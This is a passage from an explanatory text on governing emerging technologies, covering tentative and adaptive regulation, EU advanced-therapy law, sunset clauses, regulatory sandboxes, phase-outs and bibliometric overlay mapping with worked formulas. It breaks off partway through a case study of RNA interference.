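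The outcomes are also inconclusive. Celltech and the Agricultural Genetics Company both began as single firms with state backing, but only Celltech thrived. In a seminar briefing for OHE, a British health economics research organisation, Owen and Hopkins ask why Britain has produced neither large biotechnology firms like America's nor blockbuster drugs from the firms it does have. They do not think a shortage of money is the only cause. British policy may have been too changeable or too timid, or it may have helped an industry that would otherwise have been even smaller.

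Tentative policies are also unusually hard to evaluate, because a government that can change its goals can judge them by whichever goal it has met. The Business Start-up Scheme was for people starting their own businesses, its successor was for outside investors, and later reforms favoured knowledge-intensive firms. Over 2,500 companies had received money by 1988, which might count as a success for small business or a failure for high technology. Evaluators could partly address this by recording the original goal and continuing to measure progress towards it after ministers adopt a new one. To learn whether a tentative approach made a difference, they would also need a comparison, such as two regions that receive the same amount of money under the same initial rules, with officials free to revise the rules in only one.

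## When should provisional rules become firm?

A government can learn a lot from a provisional rule, but companies have to build factories and train staff while it is in force. Lyall and Tait argue that when to make rules firmer depends on how close a technology is to the market. They favour tentative governance during early research, when nobody knows whether an idea will work or what products will come of it. Once developers have particular products and markets in mind, Lyall and Tait consider tentativeness "no longer a desirable attribute" and want adaptive governance instead.

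### From tentative to adaptive governance

The transition begins when regulators decide which existing laws should cover the new technology. A sheet of skin grown from a patient's own cells, for example, could count as a medicine, a medical device or a transplant, and the choice affects which tests the developer must pay for. Regulators then keep the framework steady enough for companies to plan, but change particular requirements as evidence about benefits and risks comes in. Lyall and Tait expect public conflict to break out most often during this transition.

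Tentative and adaptive governance both allow revision, but under tentative governance people can still ask whether to develop the technology at all. Once governance becomes adaptive, Lyall and Tait expect the discussion to be more about how to use and regulate the technology and who should benefit. By then, opponents of the technology have lost the main argument, which may be partly why the transition is so contentious.

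A technology with many uses may be at several stages at once. Titanium dioxide nanoparticles can be routine in one product and experimental in another, so it seems better to judge maturity use by use. British biotechnology policy did not follow the sequence either, so Lyall and Tait's argument is better read as advice than as a description.

### Engagement without consensus

Lyall and Tait also object that many scholars of science and technology treat public engagement as if it were governance. Lyall and Tait see it as one of many influences on a decision, and point to a gap between what people say in a consultation and what a regulator with legal duties can do. The participants are unelected, and if they negotiate a compromise outside parliament, voters may struggle to tell who is responsible.

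Lyall and Tait think consensus is the wrong aim, because many disputes about the life sciences are about values, which evidence cannot settle. A group that has to agree may settle for the little that everyone can accept, and people who reject the way the organisers framed the question may feel excluded. Lyall and Tait would rather have elected politicians decide openly, knowing that some participants will lose.

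Fuchs (2024), in *Unlocking participation*, points out that the consequences of technology also fall on people who had no say in it. That is a reason to engage them even if they never reach consensus. They may also know things that experts do not, such as how workers handle a product in practice. Organisers can report several defensible options along with the disagreements, and leave the choice to ministers.

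Lyall and Tait accept much of this and offer ten guidelines for better engagement. They say organisers should be equally sceptical of evidence from companies and from campaigners, ask whose precaution is relevant, and plan how to rely more on evidence as experience accumulates. A more debatable guideline is to consider when to leave a choice to the market instead of letting one group's values restrict everyone else. Leaving the choice to the market works for a product that affects only its buyers, but many of the disputed technologies also affect other people.

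### The advanced therapies regulation

The European Union's regulation on advanced therapies covers medicines based on genes, cells or tissues. Work on it began in 2002, and officials revised the documents after each round of consultation. They brought in makers of medical devices early because some tissue products contain a device. The regulation set out broad principles so that it could accommodate new science. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, and the European Commission put the detailed data requirements in guidelines, which are easier to change.

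Parliament passed the regulation in a single reading in 2007. Lyall and Tait credit the tentative approach for this, relying partly on information from a former EMA official. They also say no other regulation had passed this way at the time, which is doubtful because single-reading agreements were already common.

Serious problems appeared when developers tried to use the regulation. They still had to test products on animals first, but the results can mean very little because an animal may reject living human cells. The regulation also created an expectation that multinational drug companies would bring the treatments to market. But the treatments were very different from those companies' usual products, and the companies were reluctant to invest.

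Lyall and Tait conclude that regulators needed to be much more adaptive once products were in development. The case also shows that consultation is limited, because people can comment only on problems they foresee. Few companies in the mid-2000s had taken living cells through the whole approval process. The easy passage through Parliament may mean only that the people consulted shared the same mistaken assumptions.

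Parliament approved a reform of EU medicines law on 25 November 2026. It enters into force on 23 December, and most of it will apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) by EPTRI, a research network on children's medicines. EMA notes that the reform amends the advanced therapies regulation. The reform also continues a shift away from animal testing. Mondaq's legal commentary *Getting Ready for the EU Pharma Package* says that an annex still refers to animal tests before clinical trials, while other provisions take a fundamentally different approach. The reform's effect on animal testing will therefore depend largely on how regulators read the two together.

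EMA will also lose its specialist Committee for Advanced Therapies, which began work in 2009. The committee does not appear in the new structure shown in *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), a presentation by DG SANTE, the Commission's health department. *Call for preserving specialized knowledge and contributions of the CAT* warns that developers could lose access to the committee's expertise. This is a particular risk for adaptive governance, because officials need to understand the products to adjust rules sensibly.

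The European Commission's separate proposal for a *European Biotech Act* (2025) would amend the advanced therapies regulation again. A company planning a ten-year programme today faces one reform that has not fully taken effect and possibly another after it.

### Two reports on bioethics

Lyall and Tait's other case is a pair of reports from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body. The working party for each report consulted the public for several months, received 80 to 90 responses, and held workshops with scientists, social scientists and policymakers.

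The 2012 report on emerging biotechnologies covered early-stage technologies, and most of its recommendations concerned research policy and funding. The working party warned against an "optimism bias" about prospective technologies and emphasised public engagement, because how people frame a question affects which technologies they develop.

The 2011 report on biofuels covered both fuels already in use and possible future ones. The working party proposed five conditions: biofuels should respect human rights, be environmentally sustainable, reduce greenhouse gas emissions overall, reward people fairly, and spread their costs and benefits equitably. It added an unusual sixth principle, that there is a duty, subject to considerations such as cost, to develop biofuels that meet these conditions and could play a crucial role against dangerous climate change.

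The contrast illustrates Lyall and Tait's argument but does not test it, because the reports differ in subject as well as stage, and Tait chaired the biofuels working party. Biofuels also fit the proposed sequence poorly, because governments set targets for using them before the working party decided when their use was acceptable.

### Review dates and sunset clauses

Legislators have several tools for keeping a rule open to revision. The main practical difference between them is what happens if nobody acts.

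| Tool | If nobody acts | Who can start a revision | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review date | The rule continues | The body that must report, then the legislature | A report on how the rule has worked |
| Sunset clause | The rule lapses | The legislature, which must vote to renew it | Whatever supporters and opponents submit |
| Experimental legislation | The exception ends and ordinary law returns | The authority in charge, then the legislature | A comparison with places or periods that had no exception |
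| Regulatory sandbox | The trial ends | The supervising regulator | Results from the firms taking part |

A review date requires someone, usually a ministry or the European Commission, to report on a law by a certain day. Officials gather experience, publish their findings and may propose amendments, which legislators can accept or ignore. The advanced therapies regulation required the Commission to report by the end of 2012, but it published the report in March 2014. One problem the report discussed was that countries differently applied the "hospital exemption", which lets hospitals treat individual patients with products that have no marketing authorisation. Developers were still complaining about the exemption in the run-up to the reform, according to Citeline's *EU Legislative Review Needs To ‘Fix The Ecosystem’ For ATMPs*.

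The Commission was later still with its 2011 definition of nanomaterials. It planned to review the definition by December 2014 and consider whether half was the right proportion of small particles. It kept that proportion in the revised definition it issued in June 2022. This may well have been the right decision, but companies had to wait for it more than seven years past the planned review date.

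A sunset clause is stronger because the rule ends on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, so the rule's supporters have to win a majority again. But useful rules can lapse by accident. In July 2023 the US Congress let a programme for protecting chemical plants against terrorism expire, although the House of Representatives had voted overwhelmingly to extend it.

The opposite risk is that lawmakers routinely renew provisional rules. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating the safety of passengers on commercial spacecraft for eight years, so the industry could gain experience first. The agency could still act after a death, a serious injury or an event that came close to causing one. Congress has repeatedly extended this "learning period", and in 2024 extended it to January 2028, 23 years after it began. Few companies were flying passengers for much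 of that time, so the industry may have had little experience to learn from. But the original deadline did not force a decision, because companies that preferred to operate without such rules could ask for another extension.

### Experiments and sandboxes

Experimental legislation suspends an ordinary rule for a limited time, place or group. Legislators specify which rules an authority may suspend, the authority grants exceptions, and evaluators compare the results with outcomes elsewhere. Legislators then extend the exception to everyone or let it end. German passenger transport law has such a clause for new forms of transport, and authorities in Berlin and Hamburg used it to permit shared minibuses that passengers book by app. In 2021 the federal parliament added permanent categories for these services to the law.

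Such experiments are misleading if only enthusiastic places take part, since the results may not apply elsewhere. Politicians may also act before a trial ends. France amended its constitution in 2003 to allow experimental laws, and in 2007 some of its départements began a planned three-year trial of a new income supplement. In December 2008, well before the three years were up, Parliament voted to extend the supplement to all of mainland France.

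A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial of a product under relaxed rules, usually with individual firms. The new EU medicines law creates sandboxes for products that cannot be developed and authorised in full compliance with existing rules. Hobbs (2026) describes the procedure in *Watchdog Wednesday*. EMA and national regulators draft a plan that identifies the regulatory problem, justifies any departure from the rules and states what they hope to learn. The Commission then sets up the sandbox by a legal act. The sandbox has an end date, and regulators review it at least once a year against agreed milestones. These provisions apply earlier than most of the reform, and EMA's chief medical officer said in October that the first sandboxes could come before the end of 2026.

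Under the original 2023 proposal, the Commission could suspend or revoke a sandbox to protect public health or if the conditions that justified it no longer applied. The law firm Covington's *EU Pharma Legislation Review Series* (2023) adds that the Commission could extend a sandbox, and that companies could not put a product on the market until it had an ordinary authorisation. The proposal therefore specified who could intervene and on what grounds, which many review clauses do not.

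Small trials are also likely to miss rare harms. If a treatment seriously injures one patient in 1,000, there is about a 74% chance that none of the 300 patients in a sandbox will be injured. Regulators who then relax the rules for everyone would be relying on very weak evidence of safety.

### Evidence from Britain's financial sandbox

In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first regulatory sandbox, in which companies test new financial products on a limited number of customers for about six months. An FCA case officer helps each company follow the rules.

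Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, tested whether entering the sandbox helped start-ups raise money. The FCA admitted 118 firms in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019. Because the groups entered at different times, the researchers could compare firms that had entered with firms that would enter later. They had usable data on 56 firms from 2014 to mid-2019. They also compared 54 sandbox firms with 158 similar firms that never entered.

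A firm had a 6.1% chance of raising money in an average quarter, and entering the sandbox increased this by 3.1 percentage points, or about half. Cornelli and colleagues also estimate that firms raised about 15% more money, with nearly the same result in both comparisons. The gain was greatest in the first year and faded after about two. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, which suggests that the case officers' advice was part of the benefit. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also reports higher survival rates and more patenting.

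The 15% figure deserves less weight than the change in probability. If firms raise money about 50% more often and the deals do not shrink, the average amount should also rise by about 50%. The discrepancy probably comes from the calculation. The researchers took logarithms of the amounts, but firms raised nothing in most quarters and zero has no logarithm, so they added one to every amount. The resulting percentage depends on whether the amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars. They got similar results from methods designed for data with many zeros, so it is more certain that funding rose than by how much.

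Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five groups and were less sure that participants benefited. They compared 46 sandbox companies with 46 similar companies using annual accounts, and 38 pairs using fundraising data. The sandbox companies did better than the others, but no better after entering than before. This suggests the FCA mainly picked good companies. With so few companies, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

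Hellmann and colleagues found that after one start-up entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry and raised more money. Imitation may be one reason. When the FCA agreed that one crowdfunding platform could check its investors with short online tutorials and quizzes, later platforms could expect it to accept the same method. But sandbox companies were concentrated in the 5% of industries that had 51% of high-growth companies, so some of this growth might have happened anyway.

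The crowdfunding example also shows how an arrangement with one company can become de facto governance for a whole industry. Neither group of researchers measured harm to customers or what the FCA learned, which matter more than fundraising if a sandbox is meant to lead to better rules.

### What openness costs

Revisable rules can deter investors and, as with British tax relief, give interest groups a chance to lobby at every review. People may also be harmed while regulators are still learning. Making rules firm early reduces these problems but makes mistakes more damaging.

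Suppose a company has engineered a microbe that cleans polluted soil and dies off each winter. There is an 80% chance that it is safe and worth £100 million, and a 20% chance that it damages crops at a cost of £200 million. Approving it outright has an expected value of £80 million minus £40 million, or £40 million.

The regulator could instead require a one-year trial. Delay and nervous investors would reduce the benefit of a safe microbe to £85 million, but if the trial revealed a harmful one, the damage would be only £20 million. A trial that always detected harm would have an expected value of £68 million minus £4 million, or £64 million. If it detected harm only one time in three, its expected value would fall to £40 million, the same as outright approval. Below that detection rate, keeping the decision open would cost more than the trial's information was worth.

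Regulators of a new technology rarely have such probabilities, but they can still ask how likely a trial is to reveal the harm that worries them. If a trial is unlikely to reveal it, reviewing the rule more often will not help much. They would do better to pay for monitoring or set a firm rule with a wide margin of safety.

Reviews could depend on evidence as well as dates. For example, regulators could promise to keep a rule for eight years unless injuries passed a stated level. Companies would know what could change the rule, and lobbyists would have fewer occasions to reopen it. But an unexpected harm would not trigger the review.

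### When a provisional measure is wrong

Now suppose the microbe survives the winter and spreads, so that a harmful one would cost £600 million whether or not the trial detected it. The trial would have an expected value of minus £52 million and outright approval minus £40 million, so the regulator should refuse both. A permit's end date does not limit the harm if the organism is still there after the permit expires.

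Provisional permission is also unsuitable when harm appears long after the review. Diseases caused by asbestos typically take decades to develop, so a three-year trial would have detected almost none of them. Chemicals that persist in soil or water cause a similar problem, because exposure continues after production stops.

A provisional ban may still be sensible in these cases. In 1974 a group of leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss safeguards, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976, which it relaxed as experience accumulated. Starting strictly was reasonable because a delayed experiment can usually be done later.

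A provisional ban on a promising treatment can also do irreversible harm, because a patient who dies while regulators wait for evidence cannot benefit from a later approval. Regulators therefore have to compare the irreversible harms of wrongly allowing a treatment with those of wrongly banning it, and consider who would suffer them. With cell therapies for fatal diseases, this may favour early access, under close follow-up, for patients who have no other treatment.

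Provisional measures are also a poor choice when people already understand the harm, because another voluntary scheme or review then mostly gives producers more time to sell.

### Ending a technology by policy

Governments sometimes have to make a firm decision to end a technology. *Technologies in Decline* (Koretsky, Stegmaier and colleagues, 2022) collects research on how technologies decline and how policy can deliberately discontinue them. This matters for tentative governance because a government that can't end a technology has limited freedom to revise its decision to allow it.

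Germany's withdrawal from nuclear power shows that reversing policy can be expensive. A 2002 law provided for a gradual phase-out. In 2010 a new government extended the reactors' lives, and in 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, it reversed the extension and set fixed closing dates. The state agreed in 2021 to pay the operators about €2.4 billion in compensation, partly for investments they had made in reliance on the extension. The last reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of an energy shortage.

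A firm decision to end the use of a technology can also encourage alternatives. In *Exploring the role of phase-out policies for low-carbon energy transitions* (2017), Rogge and Johnstone surveyed German manufacturers of renewable energy equipment and found that the nuclear phase-out had a positive influence on the manufacturers' spending on innovation. The manufacturers gained from the policy and were reporting on their own behaviour, so the survey is not a full account of the policy's effects, but it suggests that companies respond when they believe a competing technology will disappear.

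The EU's phase-out of inefficient light bulbs combined a firm goal with an adjustable timetable. From 2009 to 2012, the EU withdrew ordinary incandescent bulbs from sale in stages, starting with the brightest, so manufacturers and shops knew years ahead which bulbs would go next. Most halogen bulbs were due to follow in 2016. After a scheduled review, the Commission and member states moved that date to 2018 to give LED replacements time to become better and cheaper.

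## How is a map of an emerging technology made?

Officials may not know which laboratories work on an emerging technology, who collaborates with whom or which fields have taken it up. They can use overlay mapping to find out from the technology's publications and patents. An analyst projects these documents (the overlay) onto a fixed base map of a larger space, such as all scientific fields or the world's cities.

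*Strategic Intelligence on Emerging Technologies* (Rotolo, Rafols and colleagues, 2015), the journal version of the 2013 paper by Rotolo and colleagues, sets out the procedure. The analyst decides which documents belong to the technology, searches databases for them, and extracts details such as addresses, authors and subject classes. The analyst then chooses a base map, projects the documents onto it, repeats this for successive periods, and interprets the maps, usually with help from people who know the technology. The choices made at every step can change the result.

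### Deciding which documents count

Deciding which documents belong to a technology is called delineation. Analysts usually start with a keyword search and judge it by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the documents found that are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search finds.

If a database contained 1,000 articles about the silver wound dressings from the earlier example, a search for "silver" and "wound" in titles might find 600 articles, of which 570 are relevant. Its precision would be 95% and its recall 57%. Searching abstracts as well might find 1,500 articles, of which 900 are relevant. Recall would rise to 90%, but precision would fall to 60%, because the search would also find articles that mention silver only in passing.

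Rotolo and colleagues searched only articles' titles, because abstracts often contain technical terms that have little to do with an article's main point. In patents, they searched the claims, which define what the owner can legally enforce. More thorough methods combine keywords with citations, but they thought these would take a non-expert too long.

Low recall matters most when the missing articles differ from the ones found. For example, materials scientists may write "Ag nanoparticles" where surgeons write "silver". The search would then miss many of the materials scientists' articles, and the dressings would look more medical than they are. Title searches may also mislead over time. Once a technique is routine, researchers have less reason to name it in their titles, so a map could show decline while use is spreading. Umbrella terms can cause the opposite error. Chemists who relabelled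 their work "nanotechnology" after 2000 would make the field appear to grow, even if their experiments had not changed.

Even with a better search, analysts must still decide what counts as the technology. RNA interference, for example, is a natural process that silences genes. By 2011, articles on the molecules that scientists introduce to trigger it had levelled off at about a thousand a year, while articles on the cell's own molecules were still increasing rapidly. The field therefore looked mature if an analyst included only the introduced molecules, and booming if the analyst included both. Rotolo and colleagues left out the cell's own molecules because people mostly used the name for the therapeutic technology.

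### Choosing databases and reading the records

Every database covers some places and subjects better than others. *Regional and Global Science* (2015) applied the same overlay method to Latin American and Caribbean articles in two databases. In the main collection of the Web of Science, a large commercial database, the articles fell into 204 subject categories. In SciELO, which specialises in journals from the region, they fell into only 99, including many in social studies, health and agriculture. An analyst using only one database would get a misleading idea of what the region's researchers work on.

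Combining publications with patents helps a map cover company research, because companies may patent more and publish less than universities. But patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, so a patent map underrepresents the most recent work.

The analyst also has to clean the records, for example by merging different spellings of an organisation's name. An address shows where an author is employed, which may not be where the research took place. Silver Spring, a suburb of Washington, appeared on Rotolo and colleagues' maps as a separate city. The map also depends on how articles are counted. If authors in ten cities write one article together, integer counting credits each city with a whole article, while fractional counting gives each a tenth. Integer counting therefore favours cities whose researchers join large collaborations.

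### Choosing a base map

Rotolo and colleagues traced technologies in three spaces. The geographical space consists of places, the social space of people and organisations, and the cognitive space of areas of knowledge. These are the base maps they used in 2013 for the geographical and cognitive spaces:

| Space | What the map contains | Size in 2013 | What puts two items close together |
|---|---|---|---|
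| Geographical | Cities, on Google Maps | Worldwide | Physical distance |
| Cognitive | Subject categories | 225 | Similar citation patterns |
| Cognitive | Journals | 10,330 | Similar citation patterns |
| Cognitive | Medical terms | 822 | Use in the same articles |
| Cognitive | Patent classes | Depends on the level of detail | Similar citation patterns |

Other publications give slightly different sizes for two of these maps. Leydesdorff, Carley and Rafols (2012), in *Global Maps of Science based on the new Web-of-Science Categories*, used 224 of the 225 categories in their calculations because one was no longer in use. Leydesdorff, Rafols and Chen (2013), in *Interactive Overlays of Journals and the Measurement of Interdisciplinarity*, started with 10,675 journals, but only 10,330 had citation patterns similar enough to connect to the main map.

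A base map can hide topics that fall outside its categories. The map takes its medical terms from a 16-branch tree that the US National Institutes of Health uses to index articles. It includes only the top two levels of three branches: diseases, chemicals and drugs, and techniques and equipment. It omits the health care branch, so an analyst could not use it to see a new test becoming a subject of research on how hospitals are run.

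Subject categories cause a different problem because the database classifies journals, not individual articles. Rafols, Porter and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Science overlay maps*, note that *Nature* and *Science* belong to a "multidisciplinary" category that their map groups with the biomedical sciences. A physics article in *Nature* therefore appears among the biomedical sciences. The map's large-scale structure is more reliable. They cite a comparison of twenty maps of science, made by independent groups using different methods, which largely agreed on the core structure. The maps still differed on where to place fields such as mathematics, which has links to medicine, engineering and the social sciences.

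### Measuring similarity between fields

To place fields on a map, analysts compare what their journals cite. Suppose there are only three fields and three groups of journals for them to cite, with these numbers of citations in thousands:

| Field | To medical journals | To biological journals | To environmental journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Microbiology | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Environmental science | 0 | 3 | 4 |

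The usual measure is cosine similarity. For two fields with citation counts *a* and *b*, it is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

For surgery and microbiology, the top of the fraction is 4×0 + 3×5 + 0×0 = 15. Both square roots are 5, so the similarity is 15/25, or 0.6. Microbiology and environmental science also score 0.6, while surgery and environmental science score 9/25, or 0.36. A score of 1 means two fields divide their citations in the same proportions, and 0 means they cite nothing in common. The total number of citations doesn't affect the score, so surgery's scores would stay the same if surgeons cited everything twice as often.

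Software then arranges the fields so that similar ones are close together. With hundreds of fields, no flat map can get every distance right. On Rafols, Porter and Leydesdorff's map, palaeontology is near the science of paper and wood, although the two are not similar. Both have only weak links to other fields, so the software has little information for placing them. An analyst should check the cosine similarity of two neighbouring fields before concluding that they are related.

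### Projecting the documents

Once the base map exists, the overlay only requires counting the articles in each field for each period. Suppose researchers published 50 articles on silver dressings from 2002 to 2006, 40 in surgery and 10 in microbiology. From 2007 to 2011 they published 100, with 50 in surgery, 30 in microbiology and 20 in environmental science. The circles for the three fields grow but stay in the same places, so a reader can easily see that environmental scientists have become interested.

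The fixed positions also help readers judge how large a change is. Rafols, Porter and Leydesdorff describe a materials science department that starts publishing in the category "Nanoscience and Nanotechnology". The map shows only a small shift, because the new category is right next to materials science, whereas a bar chart might suggest a dramatic change of direction.

Mapping a small number of articles is risky because some journals are in the wrong category. If only half the articles in a category belong there, an analyst needs about 70 of them to be reasonably sure that at least 40% do. Rafols, Porter and Leydesdorff think 10 to 20 may be enough under less pessimistic assumptions. For a single researcher with 30 articles, they recommend mapping the works those articles cite.

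The length of each period also matters, because short periods may contain too few documents and long ones can hide a turning point. Rotolo and colleagues mostly used five-year periods, and got similar results on the geographical maps with three-year and seven-year periods. Analysts also have to use the same base map for every period. In 2011 the Web of Science moved a pharmaceutical journal from chemical engineering to pharmacology. If an analyst had switched to the new categories between two periods, articles in that journal would have seemed to change fields.

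Even a good overlay does not show whether the fields work together. The surgeons and microbiologists studying silver dressings might be running joint trials or might never have read each other's articles.

### Measuring how widely a technology has spread

Rao-Stirling diversity turns the spread of an overlay into a number:

$$\Delta=\sum_{i\neq j} p_i\,p_j\,d_{ij}$$

Here *p* is a field's share of the articles and *d* is the distance between two fields. A common distance is 1 minus the cosine, which gives 0.4 for surgery and microbiology, 0.4 for microbiology and environmental science, and 0.64 for surgery and environmental science.

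In the first period, surgery had 80% of the articles and microbiology 20%. The formula counts each pair in both directions, so diversity was 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.128. In the second period the shares were 50%, 30% and 20%:

$$2\times(0.5\times0.3\times0.4+0.5\times0.2\times0.64+0.3\times0.2\times0.4)=0.296$$

The result is the average distance between the fields of two articles picked at random, where the same article can be picked twice. It rises when articles spread over more fields, when they are more evenly divided among them, or when the fields are further apart. Readers cannot tell from this number alone which of these happened, so it is best to read it alongside the map.

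Leydesdorff, Rafols and Chen measured diversity using distances between journals on the map, as a share of the map's diagonal, because calculating the cosine for every pair of journals would have been too much for their software. They compared articles from the London Business School with articles from SPRU, the science policy unit at Sussex where Rafols worked. SPRU scored 0.218 and the business school 0.092 on a map that positions journals by what they cite, and 0.136 and 0.082 on a map that positions them by who cites them. SPRU was more diverse on both, but the size of the gap depended on the map. Scores are comparable only if the base map and the measure of distance are the same. Leydesdorff, Carley and Rafols report 0.856 for Oxford University, but they used subject categories, so the score does not show that Oxford is four times as diverse as SPRU.

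### Mapping collaboration

Analysts trace the social space mainly through co-authorship, linking two organisations if their researchers publish an article together. Rotolo and colleagues had no fixed base map for this space, because people and organisations constantly join and leave research networks, and many names are ambiguous. Instead, they drew the links between cities on a geographical map and drew networks of organisations separately.

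Large projects can dominate these networks because an article from two organisations creates one link, while an article from ten creates 45. One big clinical trial could therefore make a field look closely connected when most of its researchers work alone. Scientists who share samples or advice often do not publish together, and their collaboration is then missing from the network. Some common network measures also depend on the network's size, so it is hard to compare a technology's early years with a later period of rapid growth.

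### Testing whether a city stands out

A city may have many highly cited papers simply because its researchers publish a lot. Bornmann and Leydesdorff (2011), in *Which cities produce more excellent papers than can be expected?*, therefore compare the number of a city's papers that are among the most-cited 10% in their field with the number expected by chance given its total output. In a sample of psychology papers from 2008, London had 147 such papers when 71.5 were expected, and Berlin had 45 when 19.4 were expected. Berlin had 2.3 times the expected number and London 2.1 times.

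To test whether such a difference could easily be due to chance, they calculate

$$z=\frac{p_o-p_e}{\sqrt{p(1-p)(2/n)}}$$

where *n* is the city's total number of papers, *p*ₒ is the observed share in the top 10%, *p*ₑ is the expected share of 0.10, and *p* is a pooled share. If *z* is above 1.96, they count the city as significantly better than expected.

Consider a city with 9 such papers out of 40. Its observed share is 0.225, and the expected number of papers is 4. The article gives the pooled share as

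$$p=\frac{n_o p_o+n_e p_e}{2n}$$

where *n*ₒ and *n*ₑ are the observed and expected numbers. This is almost certainly a misprint. It gives a pooled share of 0.03, although a pooled share has to lie between the two shares it combines, here 0.10 and 0.225. It would also make *z* about 3.26, which looks like strong evidence. Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2011), in *The new Excellence Indicator in the World Report*, give the standard version, which adds the two numbers of papers and divides by the two totals:

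$$p=\frac{9+4}{40+40}=0.1625,\qquad z=\frac{0.225-0.10}{\sqrt{0.1625\times0.8375\times2/40}}\approx1.52$$

The city's result is not significant by this test. Bornmann and Leydesdorff would not run the test on it, because they require an expected number of at least 5, which means at least 50 papers. Their map would colour the city lime green to show that it is above expectation but has too few papers to test.

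The test is also rather cautious. It treats the expected 4 papers as if they came from a second city with 40 papers, subject to its own chance variation, although 10% is a fixed benchmark. *Statistical Significance and Effect Sizes of Differences among Research Universities* (2017) sets up the test for a single university in the same way. If each of the 40 papers independently had a 10% chance of reaching the top group, the probability of getting 9 or more would be only about 1.5%, which is fairly good evidence if the analyst chose the city in advance.

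The evidence is much weaker if the analyst noticed the city on a map of hundreds. Among 100 average cities with 40 papers each, one or two would probably do this well by luck. *Which cities' paper output and citation impact are above expectation* (Bornmann and Leydesdorff, 2011), a follow-up on information science, mapped 342 cities and advised readers to rely mainly on results significant at the 1% level. Budapest easily met that standard, with 46 highly cited papers out of 179 when about 18 were expected.

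Even a significant result does not explain why a city does well. It could reflect the work of one prolific team or of dozens. Citation counts may also be wrong. Bornmann and Leydesdorff mention a paper by the Russian physicist Vitaly Ginzburg that had received 511 citations, of which the Web of Science showed 358. Such errors could make Russian cities look worse than they are.

### What open databases and language models have changed

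The 2013 maps depended on the Web of Science, which charges for access. By 2025, analysts could use OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research from an American non-profit organisation. The CNRS, France's national research centre, announced that year that it would end its access to the Web of Science from January 2026 and turn to open databases. Open databases make it easier for outsiders to repeat and challenge a map, which Rafols, Porter and Leydesdorff consider crucial if maps are to inform policy debates. OpenAlex also covers many journals that the Web of Science leaves out. However, many of its records don't list the authors' institutions, so those articles cannot appear on a map of cities.

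Language models have probably made the most difference to delineation. An analyst can now run a broad search and have a model compare every abstract with a written definition of the technology. In the silver example, the broad search found 900 relevant articles and 600 irrelevant ones. If a model kept 95% of the relevant articles and 10% of the others, precision would be about 93%, nearly as high as in the title search, and recall would be about 86%, which is far higher.

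Those success rates are invented, and analysts have to measure the real ones by checking a sample by hand. They should also use the same model for every period, since a change of model could look like a change in the technology. The definition still depends on what the map is for, as it did with RNA interference. Researchers also use language models to write articles faster, so a rising number of publications is weaker evidence of growing research than it was in 2013.

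### What publications and patents leave out

Better searches cannot find work that nobody discloses. A company may keep a manufacturing process secret because a patent would reveal it to competitors, and military laboratories may publish nothing. A blank area on a map can therefore mean either that nobody is working there or that people are working there in secret.

Even openly published work is often missing from such maps. Leydesdorff, Rafols and Chen could match only 34% of the references in SPRU's articles to journals in the Web of Science, compared with 60% for the London Business School. They suggest that the low rate reflects SPRU's involvement in policy-oriented work and externally funded reports. A map of journal articles may therefore be least complete for research close to government, which often matters most for governance.

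These maps show only part of a technology's funding. Many articles name their funders, so an analyst can map what an agency supports, but they rarely say how much it paid. Most private investment does not appear in these databases. None of these maps would show the tax relief that helped build British venture capital, although it influenced which biotechnology firms could survive.

Informal rules are even harder to detect. After 2003, leading scientists treated Drexler's molecular manufacturing as science fiction. A map might show this as a shortage of articles, which could equally mean that the idea had failed in the laboratory. Swiss Re published its warning about nanotubes in a company report, so a search of journals and patents would miss it. An analyst might see toxicologists publishing more after 2004 but would need interviews or documents to learn that an insurer had helped make their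 subject respectable.

Most users are also missing from the map. Surgeons may publish a trial of silver dressings, but the nurses who apply the dressings and the patients who wear them usually publish nothing. Rotolo and colleagues note that products, services and changes in health are also difficult to map. A hospital could stop using the dressings while the number of articles about them kept rising.

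## What did maps of three medical technologies reveal?

Rotolo and colleagues tried overlay mapping on three medical technologies that differed in how close they were to use in patient care. Scientists use RNA interference, which silences genes, mainly in laboratories. Clinics had already adopted HPV testing, which detects the virus that causes cervical cancer. TPMT testing identifies patients whom certain drugs could poison, and doctors disagreed about whether to use it. The results first appeared in a conference paper by Rotolo, Rafols and colleagues (2013), *Mapping the De Facto Governance in the Case of Emerging Science*.

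| Technology | Articles up to 2011 | US patents granted | Where the articles spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA interference | 8,528 | 853 | Many fields, including molecular biology, oncology and chemistry |
| HPV testing | 1,560 | 77 | From oncology, pathology and virology towards public health |
| TPMT testing | 540 | 16 | From pharmacology to a few clinical specialties |

### RNA interference

A cell makes a protein by copying a gene into messenger RNA and then reading the copy. In RNA interference, short pieces of RNA cause the cell to destroy the copy, so the gene remains but has little effect. Andrew Fire, Craig Mello and colleagues described the mechanism in 1998, in experiments on worms. Biologists could then silence a gene to find out what it did, and companies hoped to treat diseases by silencing the genes involved.

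The number of articles rose from three in 1998 to 785 in 2004 and passed 1,000 in 2007. They spread quickly across many disciplines on the subject map, as one would expect of a general laboratory tool. An official could see from this map that no single profession or regulator was likely to deal with all the users.

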